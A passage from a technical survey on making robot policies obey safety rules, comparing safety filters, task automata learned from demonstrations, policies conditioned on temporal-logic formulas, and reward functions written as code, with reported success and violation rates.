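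In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) changed the demonstrations instead. They put an obstacle in the direct path of a real robot arm and compared two robot models on two tasks, with 20 runs for each combination. With ordinary demonstrations and no filter, every run ended in a collision. A filter based on AEGIS prevented all collisions, but the robots finished the task in only 5% to 40% of runs. With the filter, the completion rate rose to 65–75% when the same number of demonstrations included curved and sideways paths, and to 75–90% when the demonstrations showed how to avoid real obstacles.

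They also ran one of the models without the filter after this training. With familiar obstacles, 80% of runs were collision-free after training on varied paths and 65% after training on obstacle avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, the rates were 50% and 35%. With the filter, every run was collision-free in all four cases. So safety came from the filter, while the varied demonstrations let the policy continue after the filter intervened. The simple scenes, most of which had a single obstacle on a table, probably helped the filter prevent every collision, since a similar filter did much worse in the simulations by Hu and colleagues.

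### Filter or objective

These results suggest that a rule such as "never touch this object" does not require a readable objective. A filter needs only the rule, a model of how the robot moves and a reliable view of the object. An owner can add one to a finished policy in an afternoon, and it guarantees that the robot follows the rule when the model is accurate. Innes and Ramamoorthy's rule loss does not guarantee this on new inputs, and each new rule requires more training. But the rule loss can change the route, as it did for the pouring robot, while a filter corrects one action at a time.

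*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the rule while the model is still generating its actions. On eight of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, this method averaged 84% collision-free runs and 86% task success, compared with 75% and 80% for AEGIS. It also took about 50% more steps, and in some scenarios its average exceeded the 300-step limit that Hu and colleagues set for these tasks, so the extra successes may partly reflect extra time.

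Rules that require the robot to do something are harder for a filter to enforce. To stop the wet robot from recharging, a filter could remember whether the robot is wet and treat the charger as a wall until the robot dries off. But if the policy never learned to visit a brown tile to dry off, the robot would wait beside the charger until its battery ran out. A planner with the rule in its objective would send the robot to dry off first.

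## A task automaton learned with the safety rule built in

An underwater robot must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, while avoiding the coral. Nobody has written this task down, but the robot's operators have recordings of earlier missions, about four in five of which went to the shipwreck first. Watanabe and colleagues learn a task automaton from the recordings and then compute a strategy for doing the task somewhere new.

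The operators can also supply a safety rule before learning starts. The rule restricts how the algorithm builds the automaton, so every automaton the algorithm can produce satisfies the rule.

### Probabilities as preferences

The automaton is probabilistic, meaning that every arrow has a probability. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities along its path. In the underwater task, the robot's first move leads to an empty square with probability 0.5, to the wreck with probability 0.4 and to the fish with probability 0.1. Once the robot has visited one of the two targets, each move leads to an empty square or the other target, with probability 0.5 each.

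Suppose the robot crosses two empty squares, reaches the wreck, crosses one more empty square and finds the fish. This run has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. With the two targets swapped, the probability is 0.00625, a quarter as much. Watanabe and colleagues assume that people more often demonstrate the behavior they prefer, so they treat the more probable run as the better one.

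This measure also penalises longer paths. Every extra empty square halves the probability, so two extra squares cancel the fourfold preference for the wreck. That probably explains why the robot visited the fish first when they moved the fish onto the robot's way to the wreck. An operator who wants the wreck first for reasons unrelated to distance might not accept that trade-off.

### How merging creates unsafe sequences

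The learning algorithm first converts each demonstration into a sequence of events and arranges the sequences in a tree. Demonstrations that begin the same way share a branch until they diverge, and each node records how many demonstrations passed through it. At this stage the tree accepts only the demonstrated sequences.

The algorithm then merges pairs of nodes that seem to have similar futures, along with the branches below them. One method, ALERGIA, judges similarity with a statistical test on the counts. Watanabe and colleagues use MDI, which tries a merge and keeps it if a score for the whole automaton improves. Finally, the algorithm turns the counts into probabilities by dividing the count on each arrow by the total for all arrows leaving the same state.

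Merging lets the automaton work in a new place. If the algorithm merges the nodes before and after an empty square, the arrow between them becomes a loop, and the robot may cross any number of empty squares. But every merge like this also allows sequences that nobody demonstrated.

Some merges can be unsafe. Suppose the rule says that a robot that touches coral must leave it at the next step, and one demonstration is "coral, empty, wreck, fish". Let A be the node before "coral" and B the node after it. If the algorithm merges A and B, the "coral" transition becomes a loop, and the automaton accepts a run in which the robot stays on the coral for ten steps.

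Watanabe and colleagues prevent this with a second automaton for the rule alone. It has a state for being off the coral, a state for having just touched it, and a trap state. They run every demonstration through this automaton and attach the resulting state to each node of the tree. Node A gets "off the coral" and node B gets "just touched it". The algorithm may merge two nodes only if their attached states match, so A and B stay separate.

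This one check is enough because the rule's automaton is deterministic. If two nodes have the same attached state, any event they share leads to nodes that also have the same attached state, so merging the branches below them cannot mix safe and unsafe histories. No demonstration reached the trap state, so no node has it attached, and no path through the finished automaton can break the rule. The proof holds however few demonstrations there are and however many nodes the algorithm merges.

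Software engineers had already combined state merging with temporal rules to reconstruct models of programs from their execution records, as in Walkinshaw and Bogdanov (2008), *Inferring Finite-State Models with Temporal Constraints*. Merging is fast, but it does not always find the smallest solution. *Exact Finite-State Machine Identification from Scenarios and Temporal Properties* (2016) compared merging with slower exact methods on 100 random machines, and merging missed the smallest solution for 12 of them.

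### Coral without a coral rule

Watanabe and colleagues learned the underwater task without the built-in rule. They sampled 1,000 runs from a known automaton, and the plain merging algorithm recovered the same four states and seven arrows, with every probability within 0.02 of the true value.

The learned automaton still keeps the robot off the coral, because no demonstrated run included a coral event. Merging can rearrange demonstrated events but cannot add new ones, so the automaton has no coral arrow for the planner to use. By contrast, the driving automaton of Araki and colleagues had unreliable entries for events that nobody demonstrated.

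Building in a rule such as "never touch coral" therefore changes nothing if the demonstrators never touched coral. It matters for rules about the order and timing of events that are each acceptable in some circumstances.

However, the automaton also forbids harmless events that nobody demonstrated. If the fish swim over the wreck while the robot is there, the label for that square contains the propositions for both. None of the seven arrows covers that combination, so the planner would have to treat this lucky encounter as a failure.

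### The wet robot with a built-in rule

To test the built-in rule, Watanabe and colleagues reused the grid of lava, water and chargers and the five demonstrations from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. Their rule bans lava. It also bans charging after the robot visits the water until it has reached the drying carpet or waited ten steps. Their rule language has "always" and "next" but no "until", so the formula must list the wait one step at a time, which gives the rule's automaton 12 states.

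The merging algorithm has a setting that controls how readily it merges. At 0.4, without any safety rule, it learned that a wet robot visits the carpet before charging. It also learned that the robot must reach the charger within one step of leaving the carpet, because the robot happened to do so in every demonstration that used the carpet. If the charger were further from the carpet, a wet robot might have no permitted route to it.

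At a setting of 4, the algorithm merged almost everything. The resulting automaton, printed in the earlier conference version (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2021, *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints*), has only a start state and a finish. Water loops back to the start state with probability 0.17, and charging leads to the finish with probability 0.12. The sequence "water, charge" therefore has a probability of about 2%, although no demonstrator did it. Watanabe and colleagues call the choice of setting an open problem, which is a good reason not to let safety depend on it. With the rule built in, the same demonstrations and setting gave a five-state automaton that obeyed the rule.

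Learning took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with the 95 seconds that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reported for the same demonstrations.

### Adding the rule afterwards

The alternative is to learn the task automaton first and then intersect it with the rule's automaton. The algorithm pairs each task state with each rule state, deletes every arrow that would break the rule, and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add to 1. The result is just as safe, but for the wet robot it had 13 states and 36 arrows. Its average error in the probabilities was 0.00165, about 22 times the error with the rule built in (0.0000742).

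Watanabe and colleagues blame the deleting and rescaling for the larger error. An invented example shows another cause. Suppose ten demonstrations contain 100 steps:

| Next event | From dry states | From wet states | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty square | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Water | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Carpet | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Charger | 10 | 0 | 10 |

When wet, the demonstrator went to the carpet in half of the recorded steps. An algorithm that merges states too readily will combine the wet and dry states and add their counts. Intersection with the safety rule later separates the states and deletes the arrow from "wet" to the charger, but it can only rescale the merged counts. The wet robot therefore steps onto the carpet with a probability of 5 out of 90, or about 6%. Building the rule in would keep the wet and dry counts separate from the start.

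A planner that only compares runs could skip the rescaling. If it deleted the forbidden arrows and left the other numbers unchanged, every safe run would keep its original probability. But this would not recover the separate counts for wet and dry states.

Intersection can also create dead ends. Suppose an owner adds the rule "never step on the carpet" to an automaton in which wet robots always dry off there. The wet states lose their only route to the charger, but the arrow from dry land into the water keeps its probability, so the probabilities of all successful runs add up to less than 1. If a state loses all its arrows, the rescaling formula has no solution. The usual remedy is to delete every state that can't reach the goal. If that removes the start state, the rule conflicts with the learned task.

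Dead ends of this kind cannot appear when the rule is built in, because every node of the original tree lies on a demonstration that reached the goal, and merging only adds routes. However, every demonstration must obey the rule, which the safety proof also assumes. The roadworks speed limit in the crosswalk experiment would not meet this requirement, because the expert drivers exceeded it. Intersection can still be used with such a rule, although it may leave no way to complete the task.

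Watanabe and colleagues repeated the comparison with increasing numbers of sampled demonstrations and with both cautious and eager merging. Building the rule in gave the most accurate probabilities and the smallest automata, and none of the automata broke the rule. The 2021 version of the work reports that building the rule in was faster than the alternatives, but the later version reports that it was slower.

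### A game against the fish

The learned automaton contains no map, so to plan, Watanabe and colleagues combine it with a model of the place where the robot will work, much as the other automaton methods do. But here the fish can move, so the model is a game in which the robot and its environment take turns. Each state records where the robot is, where the fish are and whose turn it is.

Reactive synthesis computes a strategy that succeeds whatever the other player does. The algorithm treats the fish as an opponent trying to stop the robot. It also tracks two costs, energy and lack of preference. The preference cost of an arrow is the negative logarithm of its probability, so adding preference costs along a run is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

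The algorithm works backwards from the goal and stores, for each state, the pairs of costs that the robot can guarantee not to exceed. On the robot's turn, it keeps the best pairs among the available moves. On the environment's turn, it keeps the best pairs that the robot can guarantee whichever move the environment makes. In one example, the environment chooses between two states. The robot can guarantee costs of (5, 5) in the first state, and either (1, 10) or (10, 1) in the second. Before the environment chooses, the robot can therefore guarantee only (5, 10) or (10, 5). If the environment can forever keep the robot from reaching the goal from a given state, the cost of that state is infinite and the robot avoids it.

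The cost pairs left at the start form a Pareto front, a list of options in which no option beats another on both costs. The user picks one, and the algorithm extracts a strategy for it. With moving fish, one option guaranteed an energy cost of at most 40 and a preference cost of at most 40.72. Another allowed up to 59 units of energy but lowered the preference limit to 20.01. The robot could move one or two squares at a time, and longer moves used more energy but caught the fish in fewer steps. So some of the extra energy probably went toward shortening the run rather than improving the order of visits.

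| Test | New since the demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wreck and fish | Fish moved to a new square | Plan visits both |
| Wet robot | Other layouts | Plans obey the rule and reach a charger |
| Wet robot | Robot moves only diagonally | Plan obeys the rule and reaches a charger |
| Wreck and moving fish | Fish and a second vehicle move | All 1,000 simulated runs succeed |
| Charging near a pedestrian | Larger layout, moving pedestrian | Strategies avoid the pedestrian |

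Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did not run an agent in the changed layouts, and the tests on the wet robot partly fill that gap. Each static test shows only one or two plans, but on a grid where moves never fail, checking a plan once is enough to tell whether it obeys the rule.

The 1,000 runs with moving fish are weaker evidence than they look because the fish chose their strategies at random, which is easier than the worst case, and the simulation used the same model as the planner. The runs mainly confirm that the software meets the proven guarantee. Watanabe and colleagues also did not run a cloned policy or a learned reward in the new environments, so the tests do not measure how much better the automaton did than those would have.

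Balachander, Filiot and Raskin (2023), in *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, consider the opponent earlier, during merging. Their algorithm accepts a merge only if some controller could still satisfy the whole specification against a hostile environment. In one example, a controller gives two processes turns at a shared resource. Existing tools, given only the formal rules, produced a controller that alternates between the two and ignores their requests. With two short examples added, the new algorithm produced one that responds to requests. The algorithm also fills in responses to events that the examples never covered, whereas the automaton of Watanabe and colleagues forbids those events. But the user must write the core specification by hand, including what the controller has to achieve.

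### Borrowed bottles and other limits

Watanabe and colleagues also tried their method on a real robot arm that makes cocktails next to a person. The robot must pour from two bottles in either order and then from a third, while the person may borrow bottles. It learned the task from three demonstrations and a safety rule, which the researchers describe as never observing the third bottle before the other two.

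The printed formula is weaker than that. Under it, neither of the other bottles may appear at the step right after the third one appears, so a robot could pour the third bottle, pause for a step and then pour the others. The strategies in the experiment didn't do this, probably because the third bottle came last in every demonstration. In one run, the robot moved the third bottle before pouring the second, to avoid a longer trip later, so the rule evidently covers pouring a bottle but not moving it. The guarantee applies to the formula and its propositions as defined, even if the author meant something different.

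The proof also depends on how the person behaves. In the model, the person never takes a bottle the robot is holding, never borrows the same bottle twice, and returns each one within two robot actions. The proof doesn't cover a person who fails to return a bottle. It also doesn't cover a robot arm that drops one, since every action in the model has a single certain result.

The propositions must also be correct, both in the demonstrations and when the robot is working. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes point out in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) that most methods for learning specifications assume accurate recordings, although sensors fail and data go missing. Their method learns formulas rather than automata. It considers every version of each recording that differs from the original by at most a set number of errors, and looks for a short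 formula that fits at least one version of every recording. The formulas it recovered were closer to the true ones than those from existing methods.

The number of versions grows quickly. A recording of 20 steps with three propositions has 60 entries that could be wrong, which gives 61 versions with at most one error and 1,831 with at most two. The user also has to know how many errors to allow. Allowing many errors is risky for safety rules, because if a demonstrator really did touch the coral once, the method could treat the contact as a sensor fault.

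Operators can quickly add a safety rule after learning if they have kept the demonstrations, because relearning from five of them takes a fraction of a second. Without the demonstrations, they can still add the rule by intersection. Either way, the robot needs a new strategy, which takes longer to compute. On a laptop, computing the list of trade-offs took 18 minutes for the moving fish and 27 minutes for a chase involving two other agents. Operators could wait that long between missions, but probably not during one, when the robot may be drifting towards the coral.

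### States made of completed sub-goals

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) identify sub-goals, such as "the red block is here", by clustering object positions that recur across the demonstrations, without handwritten propositions. Each automaton state is the set of sub-goals completed so far, so if one person places red and then yellow, and another does the reverse, both end up in the same state. The method also avoids statistical merging, which they consider too computationally demanding for large automata.

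The algorithm found six valid orders from nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks. These are all the ways to interleave the two stacks while placing each bottom block before the one on top of it. A real robot arm then followed the most probable transition from each state. When the camera could not find the yellow block, the robot switched to another order and continued. This approach handles a missing part without solving a game against an opponent, but it does not guarantee that the robot will finish.

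The states are easy to read, and Baert and colleagues suggest that experts could adjust them. They did not test an added safety rule, but simple ordering rules should work well. For example, to require red before yellow, an owner would delete the arrow that places yellow when red is missing.

The wet robot's rule would not work, because a set of completed sub-goals does not record the order in which the robot completed them. Suppose water and carpet were both sub-goals. A robot that got wet and then dried off on the carpet would be in the same state as one that crossed the carpet and then got wet. An owner who deleted the arrow from that state to the charger would stop the dry robot too.

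## Policies trained to obey rules given at run time

The underwater robot's operators had to wait 18 minutes for a new strategy, and the crosswalk car needed retraining to obey a lower speed limit. A policy can avoid both delays if it takes the specification as an input. It trains on many specifications, and afterwards an owner can add a rule by changing the input, without modifying the network.

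Such a policy could also send the wet robot to dry off, which a safety filter cannot do. If the policy has learned to reach any colour while avoiding any other, it could follow the rule "reach brown, avoid yellow" as soon as the robot gets wet.

### Rewriting the formula at each step

In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to follow rules given at run time by giving it a randomly generated formula in every episode. The agent received a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and −1 for breaking it. The tasks with things to avoid came from over 970 million possible formulas, so most test formulas were new to the agent.

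The agent also has to keep track of what it has already done. LTL2Action handles this by rewriting the formula after every step. Suppose the task is to visit red, then green, and never touch blue:

F (red ∧ F green) ∧ G ¬blue

When the agent reaches red, the formula becomes F green ∧ G ¬blue. If the agent touches blue, the formula becomes "false" and the episode ends. One neural network encodes the remaining formula, and another uses that encoding and the current observation to choose an action.

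On a 7 by 7 grid of letters, the average reward on new avoidance tasks was about 0.97. Runs that ran out of time scored 0, which also lowered the average, so at most 1.5% of runs can have broken the formula. When the formulas combined up to three parallel tasks, instead of the two seen in training, the average fell to 0.64, so up to 18% of runs may have broken the formula.

DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) leaves less for the network to learn. Software converts the formula into an automaton, finds a path through it that satisfies the formula, and gives the policy the steps along that path. Each step lists what to reach and what to avoid. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) found in *One Subgoal at a Time* that DeepLTL did worse on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Their system, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the current step.

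### From a formula to things to reach and avoid

GenZ-LTL first turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if the run keeps returning to an accepting state forever. The automaton can therefore represent rules that never expire, such as "always avoid green". The software searches for every path from the current state to a loop that contains an accepting state. It then tells the policy to reach any combination of propositions that moves the automaton along one of these paths and to avoid any that moves it off all of them.

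One of the test formulas was:

¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow))

The agent must visit blue or magenta and then yellow, without touching green before it finishes. At the start it has two options, "reach blue, avoid green" and "reach magenta, avoid green". After either one, the only option is "reach yellow, avoid green". If an owner also banned magenta, the policy would need no further training. The software would rebuild the automaton, drop the second option and add magenta to the things to avoid.

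### Training without formulas

The policy receives no formulas during training. The training program picks a feasible reach-and-avoid pair at random. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target and then gets another pair. Touching anything on the avoid list ends the episode.

A second network predicts the worst safety signal the agent will meet from its current state, where 1 means a violation and −1 means none. The agent is trained to maximise reward while keeping this prediction at or below 0 wherever possible, using a penalty whose weight depends on the agent's situation.

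LTL2Action has only a single reward, so, like the wet robot on the slippery floor, it can favour a risky route over a safer one. Its penalty for violations does not always prevent this. Ignoring discounting, a route with a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of breaking the rule has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while a route with a 10% chance of success and no risk of a violation has an expected reward of only 0.1.

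The constraint in GenZ-LTL should prevent this, but it can allow a large risk of violation when outcomes are random. The safety network learns an average, so an accurate estimate for the bold route would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, which satisfies the constraint. Only a violation risk above 50% would break it. The estimate rises as the agent approaches danger, so the constraint may still take effect later on the route.

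GenZ-LTL also removes the colours from the policy's input. In the main simulation, the robot's lidar measures the distance to the nearest zone of each colour in every direction. The software merges these measurements into one set for the target and one for everything the robot must avoid. If green is 3 units away in some direction, yellow is 1.5 away and both are off limits, the policy receives 1.5. The network therefore has the same problem to solve for every pair of target and zones to avoid.

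### When a target is out of reach

If the automaton offers several pairs, GenZ-LTL chooses the one with the best balance of estimated reward and danger, but that pair may be impossible to achieve. Guo and colleagues tested the task "avoid yellow until you reach magenta or a place that is both blue and green" in an arena where blue and green did not overlap. They placed the blue and green zones closer to the agent than magenta, so the agent usually looked for the overlap first.

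Their solution is a time limit, set a margin above the longest time the trained policy needed for any subgoal. When the time runs out, the software marks the target as unreachable and tries the next best one. Both attempts use the same avoid list, so a failed attempt doesn't have to break the rule. The earlier systems had no such mechanism and got stuck.

If no targets remain, GenZ-LTL reports failure. This does not prove that the task is impossible, because an earlier choice may have ruled out a way to complete it. A planner with a full model could determine whether the task is possible.

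### Violation rates under new formulas

Guo and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL on 16 complex formulas it had not been trained on. Half used the grid of letters, and half used ZoneEnv, a simulated walled arena with coloured zones and a robot that steers and accelerates. They compared it with LTL2Action and DeepLTL, as well as GCRL-LTL, which picks a sequence of subgoals by a rule of thumb, and RAD-embeddings, which encodes finite automata. Each cell gives the success rate and then the violation rate, averaged over four formulas with 500 runs each.

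| System | Letters | Letters, harder | Zones | Zones, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 87%, 3% | 65%, 11% | 88%, 5% | 70%, 9% |
| DeepLTL | 87%, 0% | 76%, 1% | 91%, 4% | 87%, 3% |
| RAD-embeddings | 90%, 4% | 82%, 7% | 94%, 4% | 70%, 0% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98%, 0% | 95%, 0% | 99%, 1% | 98%, 1% |

LTL2Action did worst, with a success rate of 12% on the harder zone formulas. The violation rates of zero are rounded, so there may have been occasional violations. A low violation rate can also mean the agent achieved little, as with RAD-embeddings on the harder zone formulas.

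Rules that apply indefinitely were harder to follow. In one task, the robot had to keep visiting blue and green zones and never touch yellow or magenta ones, in runs ten times as long as the training episodes. GenZ-LTL broke the rule in 7% of runs, GCRL-LTL in 37% and DeepLTL in 39%. This task is the closest match to "never touch an obstacle", and a 7% violation rate would be too high for most real robots.

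These rates do not show how much difference the rule made, because Guo and colleagues do not report how often the robot would have touched the forbidden zones without it. In another experiment, the forbidden zone lay between the robot and its target, so the direct route broke the rule. GenZ-LTL again had fewer violations than DeepLTL, but the results appear only in a chart.

### New layouts, objects and bodies

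The zones and letters were in random positions in every run, so the layouts in the main tests were new but similar to those in training. Guo and colleagues also varied the size and number of zones. All the systems did worse when the zones were larger or there were more of them, but GenZ-LTL still had the highest success rate and the fewest violations.

GenZ-LTL succeeded in 96% of runs with objects in the four original colours, and still succeeded in 91% to 94% after the researchers added two, four or six new colours. Its violation rate stayed at 2% to 3%. The other systems have a fixed code for each colour, so even replacing blue with red makes them fail.

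However, a new proposition must come from the same type of sensor as the old ones. A speed limit would come from a different type, and Guo and colleagues call such cases an open challenge. The roadworks rule for the crosswalk car would therefore require more training here too.

The GenZ-LTL experiments also used a simulated four-legged robot, but trained new policies for it, so they did not test transfer to new dynamics. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95% of runs on the easier zone formulas and 93% on the harder ones, compared with 9% and 0% for DeepLTL. GenZ-LTL's violation rate reached 9% on one formula. The experiments did not include a physical robot.

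### A separate safety check for each action

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) separates the safety rule from the task more completely, but its method, ACQL, requires training a new policy for each specification. In each automaton state, the outgoing arrows to states from which success is impossible define the safety rule for that stage, and the other outgoing arrows define the goals. The rule can therefore change during the task. For example, an area can be off limits only until the robot reaches its first goal.

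One network estimates the future reward of each action, and another estimates the lowest robustness, or safety margin, that the robot will have from then on. The robot discards every action whose estimated margin is zero or less and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. This resembles a safety filter, but the second network learns the margins by trial and error, so it needs no model of how the robot moves.

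Constrained reinforcement learning normally adds up costs over a run. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the lowest margin with a sum of costs, the success rate on tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. A sum is harder to predict, and the robot only needs to predict whether it will break the rule even once.

They trained policies for three simulated robots, with 5 million steps for each task. These are the success rates on the tasks with safety rules:

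| Task | Point robot | Quadcopter | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, never enter the obstacle | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Avoid the obstacle until the first goal, then reach a second | 60% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Keep alternating between two goals, never enter the obstacle | 62.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The baselines were the Logical Options Framework, which penalises violations, and a method based on reward machines, which ends a run when the robot breaks the rule. Neither had a success rate above 15% on any of these tasks. The paper does not report violation rates separately, so some of the failures may be missed goals rather than broken rules.

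The point robot's 60% average success rate must come from three policies that always succeeded and two that always failed, because no other split across five training runs gives a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points. An owner could not assume that retraining with a new rule would work the first time.

Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a UR5e robot arm, which had to visit three points inside a storage cabinet without touching the wall or table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 17%. They then ran the policy on the real arm and report that this succeeded, but do not say how many trials they ran. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly.

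ACQL is proven to converge to the best policy, which never breaks the rule if that is possible. The proof assumes finite states and actions and unlimited training, and neither assumption holds for a neural network that controls a real arm. Neither ACQL nor GenZ-LTL checks its networks' estimates at run time. An owner who wants a guarantee would still need a barrier filter and an accurate model.

### Short-sighted choices

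Vaezipoor and colleagues had already shown that an agent can fail if it considers only the next subgoal. In their example, two rooms each contain a blue square, but one also contains red and the other green. The doors lock behind the agent. An agent that has to visit blue and then green, but considers only blue, picks the wrong room half the time.

In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) built a similar trap into ZoneEnv: all the green zones disappear the first time the robot enters a purple zone. On three tasks that required looking ahead, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49%, 65% and 51% of runs, while their own system, StructLTL, succeeded in 94%, 94% and 92%. On the other five tasks in this arena, both systems scored at least 92%, and GenZ-LTL needed fewer steps.

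StructLTL gives the policy the whole sequence of subgoals, each written as a short logical formula. For example, "a and not c" can replace a list of four combinations of a, b, c and d. The policy mainly pursues the current subgoal and uses the later ones to adjust how it gets there. Although training sequences had at most two steps, Jackermeier and colleagues report high success rates on some longer ones.

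In a simulated warehouse, where a robot can carry a crate and a vase while standing in a marked region, StructLTL succeeded in 80% to 99% of runs on ten tasks. GenZ-LTL could not use its merged sensor readings there, and a version without them succeeded in 6% to 99% of runs. Jackermeier and colleagues show violation rates only in a chart and describe StructLTL's as generally lower than the other systems'. Their training again scores a violation as −1, so it has the same weakness as LTL2Action when a risky route is likely to succeed.

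GenZ-LTL can also violate rules because it estimates danger only for the current avoid list. Suppose a zone next to the blue zone becomes forbidden as soon as the robot reaches blue. The robot may arrive too fast to stop before entering the forbidden zone.

Other recent work changes how the policy represents its task. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, use automata whose states carry structured information about the task, and report success on complex formulas where existing methods fail. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a formula encoder trained only through the agent's rewards can become unstable.

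### A vocabulary fixed in training

Most of these policies can handle only the propositions they trained on. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this limit by letting propositions contain numbers. The policy learns "be at position (x, y, z)" instead of a separate proposition for every location, and it accepts new coordinates at run time. An owner could then ban a new patch of floor by giving its position.

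Cloete and colleagues built their system on StructLTL and tested it in simulation. It succeeded in about 95% to 99% of runs with a four-legged robot, 84% to 96% with a pair of drones and 76% to 97% with a robot arm that moved coloured cubes. They also rewarded the drones and the arm for progress towards each subgoal, and the arm almost never succeeded without this reward. They don't report violation rates.

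Training still fixes the kinds of proposition a rule can use. A policy trained with many values of x in "speed above x" could perhaps accept a new, lower speed limit, but a policy trained only with propositions about position could not accept a speed limit.

### Detectors learned from success and failure

All the systems above receive correct labels from the simulator. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) train the detector together with the policy, using images, formulas and the final reward. If the detector's labels imply that a run succeeded but the reward is −1, training passes the error back through the automaton and adjusts the labels.

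In a grid world similar to the game Minecraft, the agent had to visit objects in order and avoid one type of object throughout. The average reward was 0.990 with the learned detector and 0.992 with perfect labels. On sequences longer than those in training, the averages fell to 0.767 and 0.745, respectively, so detector errors were not the main problem. An average of 0.767 is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 12%.

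In a second environment with continuous movement, the detector was more than 95% accurate. At 95% accuracy with independent errors, a run of 20 steps would contain at least one mistake about 64% of the time. But on tasks with nothing to avoid, the average reward fell only from 0.983 to 0.930 in the worst case. The errors probably occurred mostly at the edges of zones, where Pannacci and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the agent is close enough to count as inside.

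On avoidance tasks in this environment, the agent failed even with perfect labels, earning an average reward of about zero. An accurate detector is therefore not enough if the policy has not learned to act on the detector's labels.

The detector learned faster from avoidance tasks because every violation provided a signal. That is convenient in a simulator, but a real robot should not have to enter a hazard to learn to recognize it. Pannacci and colleagues leave to future work both noisy images and propositions about anything other than the agent's location.

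### Using a learned specification

In all these experiments, the formulas came from people or from a random generator. A learned specification could be used instead only if its propositions matched those the policy was trained on and meant the same thing in the demonstrations as at run time. The wet robot's learned rule about drying off is already in a suitable form. The crosswalk formula is not, because these policies were not trained with speed thresholds or time windows. The underwater robot's automaton would lose its preferences, since GenZ-LTL does not use probabilities on the arrows.

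Errors in a learned specification would carry over to the policy. If GenZ-LTL were given the driving automaton that requires a green light, it would presumably search for one on a road without traffic lights, run out of time and report failure.

RAD-embeddings may be the easiest system to connect, because it accepts finite automata directly. Vazquez-Chanlatte, who led the work on the wet robot, is one of its authors. Guo and colleagues' comparison did not include automata learned from demonstrations. Cho and colleagues used learned formulas in new environments, but trained new policies for them. A direct test would be to learn a formula from demonstrations, give it to an already trained policy, and count violations with and without an added safety rule.

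## Reward functions written as program code

The policies trained on formulas could not accept a speed limit unless their training had included speeds. A reward function written as code can use any quantity the simulator reports, such as a robot's speed, torso height or joint angles, so an engineer can add a rule about any of these in a line or two. The engineer then has to retrain the policy on the edited reward.

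This pseudocode rewards a four-legged robot for running at 2 metres per second:

```
def reward(robot):
    speed_error = abs(robot.speed - 2.0)
    total = exp(-speed_error)
    return total
```

The first line names the function and its input, the robot's current state. The second calculates how far the speed is from 2 metres per second, in either direction. The third turns that error into a score, which is 1 when there is no error and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows. The last line returns the score to the training algorithm, which runs the function at every time step.

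A robot that drags its belly along the ground at the right speed gets full marks. To discourage this, an engineer could add two lines:

```
def reward(robot):
    speed_error = abs(robot.speed - 2.0)
    total = exp(-speed_error)
    if robot.torso_height < 0.30:
        total = total - 0.5
    return total
```

The "if" line checks whether the torso is below 30 centimetres, and the next line subtracts 0.5 from the reward at every step when the torso is that low. Anyone who reads code can find the rule, its threshold and its weight.

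It is harder to tell whether the trained robot will obey the rule. Suppose it can reach 2 metres per second only in a crouch, which scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it can run upright at 1.5 metres per second, it scores 0.61, so staying upright is better. If it can manage only 1 metre per second upright, it scores 0.37, and the best policy breaks the rule at every step. A penalty weight above 0.63 would fix this, but that threshold can't be worked out from the code alone because it depends on what the robot's body can do. In a weighted sum, enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for a violation, as it did for the robot that crossed lava.

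### A model that revises its own rewards

*Eureka* (2023) is the best-known early system in which a language model writes the reward. The model receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes several reward functions. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and a separate task score measures how well each policy does. The model then receives the best reward function, its score and a record of how each term changed during training, and writes a new batch. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

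*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) includes the log of one such revision, for a four-legged robot that has to balance on a yoga ball. The first reward penalised jerky movement with a weight of 0.1. Given the training record, the model raised the weight to 0.5 and strengthened the reward for staying on the ball.

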